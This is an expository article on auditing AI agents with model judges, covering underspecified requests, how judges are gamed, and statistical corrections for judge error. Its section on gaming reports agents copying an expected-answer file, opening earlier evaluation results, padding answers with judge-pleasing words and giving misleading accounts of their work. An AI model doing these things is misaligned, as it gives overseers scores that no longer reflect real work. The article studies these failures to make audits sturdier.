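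A rubric can also replace the user's question with a similar one. The researchers had an AI agent improve the verifier's instructions, and the agent added a rule against this. In the rule's example, a user asks how many people work remotely, but the rubric checks the number of remote job adverts, so it would pass a wrong answer.

A judge should still enforce some unstated requirements. People who ask for a laptop don't usually add that it should switch on, or that the agent shouldn't buy a second one. Under the weighted rule, a judge can identify such requirements by asking what share of the people who might send the request would object if the result didn't meet them. Nearly all would object to a laptop that doesn't work, so a judge should require a working one. Far fewer would object to a 14-inch screen, so a judge who insists on 16 inches has invented a criterion.

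### What agents do with incomplete instructions

Huang and colleagues measured what happens when agents get incomplete instructions. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, and wrote seven versions of each. One version had full instructions, and the other six had an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. In the full version of a file-counting task, for example, the agent had to give an exact line count. In the ambiguous version, it had to give a suitable summary, and in the version with a missing goal, the instructions named the file but didn't specify a result.

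Five models each tried every version three times with each of four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its input, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers checked separately whether each run completed the task and kept to the constraints, and counted it as a success only if it did both. They judged every run against the full instructions, so the scores follow the hidden-specification rule.

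| Version | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Success | Estimated success if users answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
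| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Unclear goals and context mostly stopped agents from finishing. Unclear constraints didn't stop them, but agents then broke rules that were unstated or ambiguous. In a scheduling task with an ambiguous constraint, for example, the request prohibited material that was clearly secret, but the tool information presented the user-profile tools as a resource for the job.

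The scoring rule matters most when the request omits the constraint. Every run that completed the task in that version broke an unstated rule, so the success rate is 0%. A judge who ignored unstated rules would report a success rate of 77.5%. Neither rate is fair to the agents in every case. An agent shouldn't need to be told to leave stored passwords alone, but it can't know that an ordinary-looking profile is off limits unless it is told.

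The last column is an estimate because agents that asked a question got no reply. For each run with a question, Huang and colleagues substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. With this substitution, a missing goal is less damaging than an ambiguous one, because agents asked more often when the goal was missing. If the runs with questions came from tasks of average difficulty, the gains imply that agents asked in roughly a third of runs with a missing goal but in only about 4% of those with a missing constraint. Agents can notice a missing goal more easily because a request that omits a prohibition can still look complete.

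Giving credit for questions can also change which system looks better. Across the six incomplete versions, the Codex harness had a success rate of 22.2%, compared with 19.9% for NullClaw. But agents in NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other harnesses, and the estimate that credits questions put NullClaw 6.4 points ahead of Codex. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that users can supply everything missing and that the agent will then do as well as if it had known from the start.

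#### Ask, assume or unaware

Wen and colleagues tested research agents by having a model remove scope, technical terms and preferences from the questions in three benchmarks, then checking the shortened questions by hand. Three agents answered both the complete and the shortened questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every answer against the benchmark's standards for the complete question, so this test also used a hidden specification.

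A smaller model sorted the responses to shortened questions into three groups. "Ask" means that the agent asked the user for clarification instead of answering. "Assume" means that it recognised the gap, stated an assumption and continued. "Unaware" means that it answered without showing any sign of having noticed. The sorting agreed closely with people's on a sample of 192 responses, with a kappa of 0.92. These are the results for one benchmark, ResearchQA, when the questions had lost all three types of information:

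| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, shortened question | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.791 | 0.294 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.610 | 0.215 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.840 | 0.334 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Scores fell by 60% to 65% on this benchmark and by 26% to 53% on the other two. Removing only the preferences usually lowered them much less than removing the scope or the technical terms. The answers' citations supported their claims about as often as before, so a judge that checked only this support would have missed the problem.

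One original question was about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils removed. When the question no longer mentioned tonsils, DR Tulu wrote more about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The new answer is less useful to someone who wanted to know about tonsils, but it's a reasonable answer to the question the agent received, and a judge who accepted any reasonable reading would probably pass it. The fall in scores therefore shows how much users lose by leaving details out. It isn't the agents' error rate, because DR Tulu couldn't have found out by searching which patients the user had in mind.

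In three of the four types of shortened question, agents that stated an assumption lost more points than agents unaware that information was missing. This doesn't show that stating assumptions makes answers worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice missing information mainly when the gap is severe, and those answers would have scored badly anyway. The scores also don't reflect that a stated assumption lets the user see at once if the agent has misunderstood her.

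The same scoring may penalise responses that only ask for clarification, since they contain none of the facts that a ResearchQA rubric checks for. If GPT-5.4's questions all scored 0 and counted towards its average of 0.215, its actual answers averaged about 0.26.

### Testing a judge when several verdicts are defensible

Underspecified requests also make it harder to choose a judge. Researchers usually ask each annotator for one verdict, take the majority verdict as the reference label and prefer the judge that matches it most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can select the wrong judge when more than one verdict is defensible, which is called rating indeterminacy. An annotator who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to pick one, and people may tend to pick one answer while a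 model tends to pick the other.

Suppose annotators look at 100 recommendations, of which 40 are clear successes and 30 are clear failures. They find either verdict defensible for the other 30 but choose "success" when they have to pick. Judge X marks all 30 of these as successes and gets 10 of the clear cases wrong. Judge Y marks all 30 as failures and gets every clear case right.

| | Matches the forced labels | Gives a verdict that annotators find defensible |
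|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 90% | 90% |
| Judge Y | 70% | 100% |

The forced labels favour X, although only X made any mistakes. To avoid this, Guerdan and colleagues have annotators mark every verdict they consider reasonable, and call the resulting set of verdicts a response set. A researcher can then distinguish a judge that contradicts the annotators from one that chooses differently among verdicts the annotators consider reasonable.

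The researchers applied the idea to five model judges that rated online comments for toxicity. The dataset contained only forced choices and didn't measure how many of the people who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted that label, so the researchers had to assume a share. When they assumed 20% or less, choosing a judge by the forced labels still picked the best one. At 30%, the judge chosen this way made the same decision as people on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for the best judge.

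The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the tests to 11 rating tasks and nine models. Judges selected using forced labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

An audit form could also offer "depends on what the user meant" as an answer and ask the annotator to list the possible meanings. This simpler change may help, since in the researchers' simulations, one rating per item with a "maybe" option worked about as well for selecting judges as three ratings per item without it.

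Model judges can keep this information too. A language model assigns a probability to each possible verdict, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that averaging the verdicts, weighted by these probabilities, consistently gave a better measure than taking the most likely one. But the probabilities reflect the model's confidence, not how many users hold each reading. The small search judges that were over 95% confident in contradictory choices would not help find ambiguous requests.

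Response sets help an auditor choose a judge but don't determine which success rate to report. In the example, a judge that passes the 30 open cases and gets the rest right reports a success rate of 70%. Judge Y reports 40%, and annotators would find every verdict from both judges defensible. An auditor can report the range from 40% to 70%, then ask some of the users behind the open cases what they meant. If two-thirds of those users got what they wanted, the weighted estimate is 60%.

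## Can judges be gamed?

A judge's weaknesses can produce false passes whether or not anyone means to exploit them. Suppose a user asks for a quiet laptop under $800. The judge may pass a loud one because a review on its product page contains the words "quiet laptop", even though the reviewer advised against buying it. The developers may have tuned the agent on the same kind of judge that later audits it, so that it recommends whatever that judge tends to approve. Or the agent may report that the laptop is quiet without having checked, and the judge may accept the claim. A defence against one of these problems may not help with the others.

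### Irrelevant text that contains the query

Alaofi and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2024. They collected 4,222 passages that seven search systems had returned for 129 TREC queries and that NIST's assessors had graded. Nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI graded the same passages, each with three prompts. On yes-or-no labels, most of the larger models agreed with the assessors about as well as people had agreed with one another in earlier studies, and GPT-4o did about as well as the best of those people.

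However, the models usually labelled more passages relevant than the assessors, who had found 33% relevant. Alaofi and colleagues give detailed results for 15 combinations of model and prompt, covering the five best models. In 11 of them, the model labelled at least half of the passages relevant. In the other four, three of which used GPT-4o, it labelled 31% to 41% relevant.

Wrongly accepted passages tended to contain more of the query's words than correctly rejected ones (81% compared with 71% on average for GPT-4o). To test whether the words themselves were responsible, the researchers added the query to strings of random words and to real passages that both the assessor and the model had rejected. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 26% of these random strings. It raised its grade for the real passages more often, but usually only to a 1, which still counts as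 not relevant when TREC converts grades to yes or no. GPT-4o was much harder to fool, especially with random words.

A judge's agreement with people only roughly predicted how well it resisted gaming. Across all 27 combinations of model and prompt, agreement (measured by kappa) had a correlation of −0.68 with the size of the errors on these tests, so it accounts for less than half of the variation in error size. The simplest prompt did well on agreement but was more vulnerable than the others. This matters for audits because search systems often return irrelevant pages since the pages contain the query's words.

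Adding the query to an irrelevant passage can still fool some newer models. In Yu and colleagues' study of overrating by four small search judges, Gemma 3 gave the top grade to most irrelevant passages once they contained the query, while Mistral and Qwen 3 were fairly resistant. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested two larger open models from 2025. Adding the query raised false positives from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. Elsewhere the paper gives starting rates of 19% and 23%, which would make the increases larger. None of these tests covers the strongest models of 2026. GPT-4o's results suggest that those models would do better, but an auditor should test her own judge before assuming so.

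Vo and colleagues also tried a filter in which a language model removes suspicious text before the judge reads the passage. The filter reduced false positives to 21% and 29%. It worked less well against other irrelevant additions, where Qwen's false-positive rate was still as high as 35%, and it sometimes removed legitimate content.

### When a system and its judge make the same mistakes

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) describes a set of search results that a University of Waterloo team built to expose a different problem. The team entered it in the TREC 2024 track that used UMBRELA as a judge. They pooled results from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs, and ordered the results by its verdicts. Of 75 entries, theirs ranked fifth with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with human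 labels. The team hadn't used UMBRELA's exact prompt, so a similar method was enough to reach fifth place. People judged results for only 27 of the track's 301 queries, so chance may explain some of the drop.

Building a judge into a system can also bring real improvement. When the same team used a model's grades to re-sort the track's baseline results, the baseline rose from ninth to fourth place under human labels. The problem arises when a similar judge then measures the improvement.

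Suppose an agent chooses from 100 laptops, of which 20 suit the user. A judge accepts all 20, but it also accepts 20 of the 80 that don't. The developers then have the agent recommend only laptops that this judge accepts. The table compares the judge's verdicts with those of another judge that has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes:

| | Recommendations that suit the user | Pass rate, judge built into the agent | Pass rate, unrelated judge |
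|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommends at random | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Agent recommends only what the first judge accepts | 50% | 100% | 63% |

The agent's true success rate has risen from 20% to 50%. But the first judge now passes every attempt, including all the failures, so it overstates the success rate by 50 points instead of 20 and can't detect any further improvement. The unrelated judge overstates the success rate by only 13 points.

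Real search systems show the same effect. In the re-sorting experiment described earlier, every entry in the track used UMBRELA's grades, and UMBRELA's ranking disagreed with the human one most at the very top. Clarke and Dietz report a tau of −0.40 among the top five, meaning the two rankings put seven of the ten pairs in opposite order, though five systems are too few to show much. Among the top 20, tau fell only from 0.51 before re-sorting to 0.44 after, so UMBRELA was already poor at ranking the best systems.

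#### Learning the test

Developers may also know, or guess, what the judge will look for. Dietz, Li and colleagues (*Insider Knowledge*, 2026) built a system that writes reports with citations and tested it on 19 requests. A model judge checked each report against a list of facts that people had compiled from the source documents, and checked whether the citations supported the sentences. When the system discarded sentences that failed the judge's citation test, its citation score rose 18–20%. When the system also had the list of facts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

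Near-perfect scores are unsurprising when the system is given the list, because the list effectively contains the answers. The system's ability to guess some of the facts without seeing the list is more worrying. The researchers also compared two reports on one topic, one written with the inside knowledge and one without, and couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts. One of them did find the citations more trustworthy in the report written with it, so part of the gain may have been real.

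Results from TREC 2025 suggest the same. On a track with an automatic judge, the versions of the system that filtered their citations all scored between 0.97 and 0.99 for citation support. On another track, human annotators scored different versions from 0.59 to 0.80. The two tracks set different tasks, which could explain some of the gap, but the human scores varied much more, which makes it easier to tell a good version from a poor one.

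A judge can be gamed without anyone intending it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score from a model judge. It eventually made the agent add words that scored well with the judge to every answer, which raised the score without improving the content.

Feedback from a judge can even make a system worse if the judge can't see information it needs. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had systems revise their answers using a judge's reports. When the judge couldn't see the material that the answers had to respect, its feedback lowered the systems' scores both at following instructions and at answering questions. The instruction-following scores fell further with each round of feedback. Scores still fell when the judge could read the user's request but not the constraints. If the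 $800 limit is in the shopper's profile and the judge reads only "find me a quiet laptop", its feedback could steer the agent towards quieter laptops that she can't afford.

The information shown to the judge mattered more in these tests than which of three judges was used, even though their prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. A company that trains agents on a judge's verdicts should therefore check what the judge is shown before paying for a better model. In MobileJudgeBench, phone agents did worse when the judge that rewarded them was less accurate.

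### False accounts and copied answers

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an agent's written account of its work can raise model judges' false positives, even when the agent's actions stay the same.

An agent can also pass by finding the expected answer instead of working it out. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, describe an agent at the data company Scale that had to write two financial risk reports. It opened the file of expected answers, copied them word for word and passed. In early tests for *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents could likewise open folders containing results from previous evaluations.

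Neither case shows that the agent meant to deceive anyone, and an auditor doesn't have to settle this. She can keep expected answers, rubrics and earlier verdicts where the agent can't open them, and search its trajectory for attempts to open them. Scale treats a weak rubric and a cheating agent as separate problems, because an agent can benefit from a careless rubric without doing anything wrong.

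### Failures that graders don't notice

Scale's tests also show that a grader can give credit for something it hasn't checked. Shi and colleagues' model judge gave a financial memo only 0.5, although they knew the memo was correct. The software that prepared the memo had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The judge still marked the chart criteria as met, while noting that it couldn't verify them.

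After a vision model processed the charts, the correct memo scored 0.98. The judge also lowered another memo's score to 0.35 because a bar mistakenly showed a gain instead of a loss.

Ordinary checking programs can't be swayed by an agent's explanation, but they miss anything they weren't written to check. Scale had coding models write 603 such programs, and all of them gave full marks to the correct answers. For 38 tasks, Shi and colleagues then changed the most important number in the finished document, the kind of error that would make it useless to a client. None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted document, and 25 still gave it 100%. In the other 13 cases, one of the checks caught the error, but the overall score fell by only between 0.4% and 10.7%.

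The scores fall only slightly because they are averages. Suppose a rubric for the laptop request has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is the price. An agent that fails the price criterion by recommending a $1,400 laptop, but meets the other nine, still scores 90%. Scale's remedy is to fail the whole result if an essential fact is wrong and use the average only to compare results that pass. Someone still has to decide which facts are essential, and an underspecified request may not make that clear.

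### How people can be misled

Human raters have some of the same weaknesses. Alaofi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that matching words influence people's relevance judgements. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that people can no longer rely as much on whether a result looks convincing, because developers optimise generative models to produce what people find plausible.

An agent's text may reveal very little about what it did. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read responses from AI systems that had been told how to carry out a task. From the text alone, they tried to tell which systems had followed the instructions, which had done so partly, and which had only claimed to. Their kappa was 0.13, and the majority didn't correctly identify any of the 15 responses from systems that had followed the instructions, which suggests that suspicion alone won't make judges accurate.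 The researchers designed the task to be hard, so ordinary reports may be easier to judge.

Showing people a model judge's verdict adds another risk, because they may defer to it when it is wrong. When annotators in CUAVerifierBench changed their verdicts, they nearly always moved towards the model's, but nobody tested them with a deliberately wrong one. *EduPanel* (2026) ran that test with experts who rated teaching videos. The experts caught only 44% of the errors planted in the model's output and objected to 10% of its correct verdicts.

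But most of the experts who missed an error didn't adopt it. They revised 21% of their 312 ratings on the planted cases, and 17% of those revisions (about 11) went in the wrong direction. People who check a model's verdicts may therefore keep their own sound opinions and still let its mistakes through. That is a problem if the audit reports the model's verdict whenever no one objects.

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz and colleagues suggest slipping wrong labels into annotators' work and rewarding people who find them. This tests whether annotators are paying attention, although those who catch crude errors may still miss subtle ones.

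### Giving priority to observed evidence

A judge can check an agent's claims against what its tools returned or its screen displayed. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured how much this helps, using agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated medical record system. Ghafouri took correct runs and planted one error in each copy, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six open models then judged the 416 faulty copies and the correct originals. The measure was

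discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything scores 0. These are the averages for the six models when the prompt told them to examine each step:

| What the judge saw | Discrimination, errors that left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination, errors that changed it | Correct runs flagged |
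|---|---|---|---|
| Request and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The record system's responses helped a lot because the judge could check the agent's claims against them. The agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered discrimination by 0.18 on errors where the agent misreported a value. An auditor who wants a verdict on the outcome could reasonably leave it out.

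A judge may have the evidence and still not use it. Ghafouri reviewed 40 explanations from judges that had called a run safe. In nine, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but still passed the run. A judge's instructions should therefore specify which source takes precedence, as the Universal Verifier's instructions do for conflicts between a screenshot and the agent's account.

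The evidence can be incomplete, as with Scale's missing charts, or misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes how misleading wording in a tool's output can fool both agents and the models that check them. For example, a shop might label every laptop it sells "whisper-quiet", and an agent could quote the label accurately and still recommend a loud laptop.

### Checking the resulting state

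If an agent says it bought a laptop, the shop's order history can confirm it. VeriCUA's lower false positive rates support this kind of check, which doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or on what was on the screen. But a correct final state doesn't show that the agent followed the required steps. The original grader for Ghafouri's tasks checked answers and orders, and it passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory test, because the order was unchanged. A program that checked the required steps caught all 38.

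The skipped test may not matter to a verdict on the outcome if the order was right, but it matters a great deal if the agent was only lucky. A state check is also limited to what the stored data can show. The order history shows which laptop the agent bought, but not how loud it is or whether the shop had a quieter one.

### Planting known failures

An auditor who plants a failure in a run knows the right verdict, but Mohammadi (2026) explains in *trajectory-judge* that she also needs the original run for comparison. Mohammadi planted single faults in runs from a simulated customer-support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, yet a judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply flagged 34% to 76% of them. It flagged the correct originals exactly as often, so it hadn't detected the faults. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it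 caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

That judge still missed most invented promises. In another 50 runs, Mohammadi added one of four to the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one of the promises all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. An auditor who had tested only the promise it always caught would have thought the judge checked replies reliably.

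Real failures can also be harder to spot than planted ones. In an updated run, the step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. Mohammadi then had a language model handle 60 customer requests, and an automatic checker flagged 13 of those runs, all for stopping early. The judge caught only 6 of the 13. In the 7 it missed, the agent ended with a reply that sounded like a solution, and none of the planted cases ended that way. Thirteen runs are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely.

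Combining different checks catches more kinds of failure. In Ghafouri's test, a majority of the six judges caught 87% of the planted errors, the program that checked the steps caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. Ghafouri designed both the errors and the program's rules, so the combination would probably catch a smaller share of errors that nobody had anticipated.

Failures are also far more common in tests that plant them than in ordinary use. If only 1% of runs contained an error, about three in four warnings from Ghafouri's strongest judge would be false alarms. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), which planted defects in software diagrams, warns that a judge can do well on such tests without doing well against human labels, or the reverse. An auditor therefore needs to check a judge against both planted failures and human labels.

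### Keeping the audit judge out of training

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz and colleagues recommend that evaluators reserve a model family for judging, hide its identity and prompt from developers, and change judges periodically. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how publishers try to get their pages into AI-generated answers, says the risk is greatest when one model rewrites the text, answers the query and scores the result. It advises keeping at least one measure that doesn't depend on a judge.

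In the laptop table, a separate judge reduced the overstatement from 50 points to 13, but only because its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's. Models from different companies often learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes will overlap to some extent. Keeping a judge's details secret also gives limited protection, since the Waterloo team didn't need UMBRELA's exact prompt to game it. If developers see the audit score after every change and keep only the changes that raise it, they are tuning the agent to the audit judge even if they never learn which model it is.

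### Holding back human-labelled cases

Checking a judge against human labels that neither its developers nor the agent's have seen can show when the judge's scores no longer track whether the agent did what its user asked. It also protects against overconfidence in the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the developers adjusted a judge until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 software projects, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 include the original 15, the judge agreed with people on about 41% of the other 39.

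*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes a related approach. Experts decide which pieces of information a good answer needs, and a model only does the repetitive work of checking whether each answer contains them. The model can still make mistakes in matching, but it can't change the experts' standard for a good answer.

Held-back cases protect an audit only while they remain hard to predict. The report-writing system in *Insider Knowledge* predicted some of its judge's facts from the documents, without any leak. Their labels can also be wrong if the labellers relied on the agent's account instead of the evidence. Developers learn something from every result they see, and new agents fail in new ways, so the auditor has to keep adding newly labelled runs from the agent her company currently uses.

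## How should an audit correct for its judge's errors?

An auditor can measure how often a judge passes failures and rejects successes by testing it on human-labelled cases that nobody has used to tune it. With those two error rates, the auditor can estimate the share of runs that succeeded from the share the judge passed. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model judges.

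### Working back from the pass rate

The runs that a judge passes are the real successes it recognises plus the real failures it misses. If θ is the agent's true success rate, FNR the judge's false negative rate and FPR its false positive rate, then

pass rate = θ × (1 − FNR) + (1 − θ) × FPR

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (pass rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

On Microsoft's in-house web runs, WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o had a false negative rate of 0.24 and a false positive rate of 0.45. If an agent truly succeeds 30% of the time, this judge correctly passes 0.30 × 0.76 = 22.8% of its runs and wrongly passes another 0.70 × 0.45 = 31.5%, for a total of 54.3%. Applying the correction to that total gives (0.543 − 0.45) / (0.76 − 0.45) = 0.30, the agent's true success rate.

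The table repeats the calculation for two other judges from the same comparison, and adds an agent that truly succeeds half of the time.

| Judge | FNR | FPR | Pass rate, true rate 30% | Pass rate, true rate 50% | Gap between the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.45 | 54.3% | 60.5% | 6.2 points |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.33 | 0.22 | 35.5% | 44.5% | 9.0 points |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 21.1% | 34.5% | 13.4 points |

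The true gap between the two agents is 20 points, but the measured gap is smaller with every judge. Subtracting one agent's measured pass rate from the other's cancels the FPR term and leaves the true gap multiplied by 1 − FNR − FPR. This factor, called Youden's J, is 0.31 for the first judge, 0.45 for the second and 0.67 for the third. A judge with a J of 0 passes failures as often as successes, so no correction can recover anything from its verdicts.

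A raw pass rate can also be right by luck. Wrong passes and wrong rejections cancel exactly when the true success rate is FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is 65% for WebVoyager's judge. The judge overrates agents below that level and underrates agents above it. Its raw estimate looked accurate on the in-house runs because their success rate, 58%, was close to 65%, but it would give an agent with a true success rate of 30% nearly double that score.

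### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

The correction needs error rates, and an auditor only has estimates of them. Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty:

1. Run the judge on all n runs and record its pass rate, p.
2. Have people label a calibration sample, and run the judge on that too.
3. Calculate FNR from the m₁ runs that people passed and FPR from the m₀ runs that they failed.
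4. Calculate θ with the correction.
5. Calculate its variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / (1 − FNR − FPR)²

6. Report θ plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, for a 95% interval.

For small samples, the method also adds one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to the counts behind each error rate before step 4, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. This matters for the Universal Verifier, because a false positive rate of 0.01 on 59 failures means about one mistake at most, so the real rate could easily be several times higher.

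Dividing by J causes most of the added uncertainty. Suppose an agent has made 10,000 runs, of which 30% succeeded, and people label 140 chosen at random, finding 42 successes and 98 failures. Without the small-sample adjustment, the interval for WebVoyager's judge is 30% plus or minus 26 points. If the auditor ignored the judge and used only the 42 successes out of 140, she would get 30% plus or minus 8 points.

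Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than human labels alone. If the judge's two error rates are equal, each has to be below about 15% for an agent that succeeds half the time, and below about 7% for one that succeeds 10% or 90% of the time. None of the seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier case.

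That comparison concerns precision, and the correction does remove the bias. In simulations with 200 human labels, intervals built from the corrected pass rate contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while those built from the raw pass rate almost never did.

### Prediction-powered inference

A better use of the same 140 labels is to measure how much the judge overrates or underrates the agent on average, and subtract that. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general method, which works for grades and process scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts:

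1. Choose runs at random and have people label them.
2. Run the judge on those runs and on all the others.
3. Average the judge's verdicts on the runs without human labels, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0.
4. On the labelled runs, subtract each human verdict from the judge's verdict and average the differences.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from the result of step 3.
6. For a 95% interval, add and subtract 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / number of labelled runs + variance of the judge's verdicts / number of other runs).

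In the example, WebVoyager's judge passes about 54.3% of the unlabelled runs. On the 140 labelled runs, the judge passes 76 and people pass 42, so its pass rate is 34/140, or 24.3 percentage points, higher than people's. Subtracting 24.3 points from 54.3% gives a corrected pass rate of 30%.

If the judge is poor, the differences vary so much that the estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting how much the judge counts:

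estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the other runs − judge's average on the labelled runs)

With λ at 0, the judge has no influence, and with λ at 1 the method is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The software picks the value that gives the narrowest interval, here about 0.26 for WebVoyager's judge and 0.83 for the Universal Verifier. These are the approximate margins, in percentage points either way, for the agent with 10,000 runs and 140 labels:

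| Method | WebVoyager, GPT-4o | WebJudge, o4-mini | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 25.7 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.5 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 7.3 | 6.9 | 5.0 |

The order of the last three rows holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples even the untuned version has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. An auditor using human labels alone would need about 323 of them to get a margin of 5 points. Using the Universal Verifier as well would cut that to about 140, but using WebVoyager's judge would cut it only to about 297.

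For yes-or-no verdicts, an auditor can correct for the judge's errors without special software. The auditor finds what share of the judge's passes are real successes, does the same for its rejections, and averages the two shares, weighting each by how common that verdict is. Chen and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the tuned method in large samples. For WebVoyager's judge, passes make up 54.3% of verdicts, and 42% of passes and 16% of rejections are real successes, so the estimated success rate is 0.543 × 0.42 + 0.457 × 0.16, or 30%.

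The older Rogan–Gladen correction has the advantage that it can still work when the labels come from an agent with a different success rate. Suppose they came from an earlier version of the agent that succeeded 50% of the time, and that WebVoyager's judge overrated that version by 10.5 points. Subtracting 10.5 from 54.3 would give the current agent 44% instead of 30%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 30%, because the judge's error rates can stay the same when the success rate changes. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason, but an auditor who reuses old error rates assumes that they also hold for the new agent's runs.

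### When the judge treats two agents differently

That assumption can be badly wrong when the agents write differently. Suppose one agent names a laptop in one plain line, while another, tuned on clicks, recommends popular laptops in fluent, persuasive paragraphs. The judge rejects 30% of each agent's successes, but it passes 35% of the fluent agent's failures and only 10% of the plain agent's, because the fluent agent's writing persuades it.

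| | Plain agent | Fluent agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Judge's pass rate | 40% | 49% |
| Corrected with the plain agent's error rates | 50% | 65% |
| Corrected with each agent's own error rates | 50% | 40% |

The fluent agent is worse than the plain one, but it wins by 9 points on the judge's raw verdicts. If the auditor measures the judge's errors only on the plain agent's runs and uses them to correct both agents' scores, the fluent agent's lead grows to 15 points. The audit would then reward persuasive recommendations of popular products, as the click log does.

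*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which correcting two models' scores with shared error rates made the comparison less accurate. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49, so the wrong result looked both large and certain. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

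A judge is sometimes too poor to use, even with correction. Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval ran from Gemma 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The tuned prediction-powered method, also with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead. But its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the true lead, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded it.

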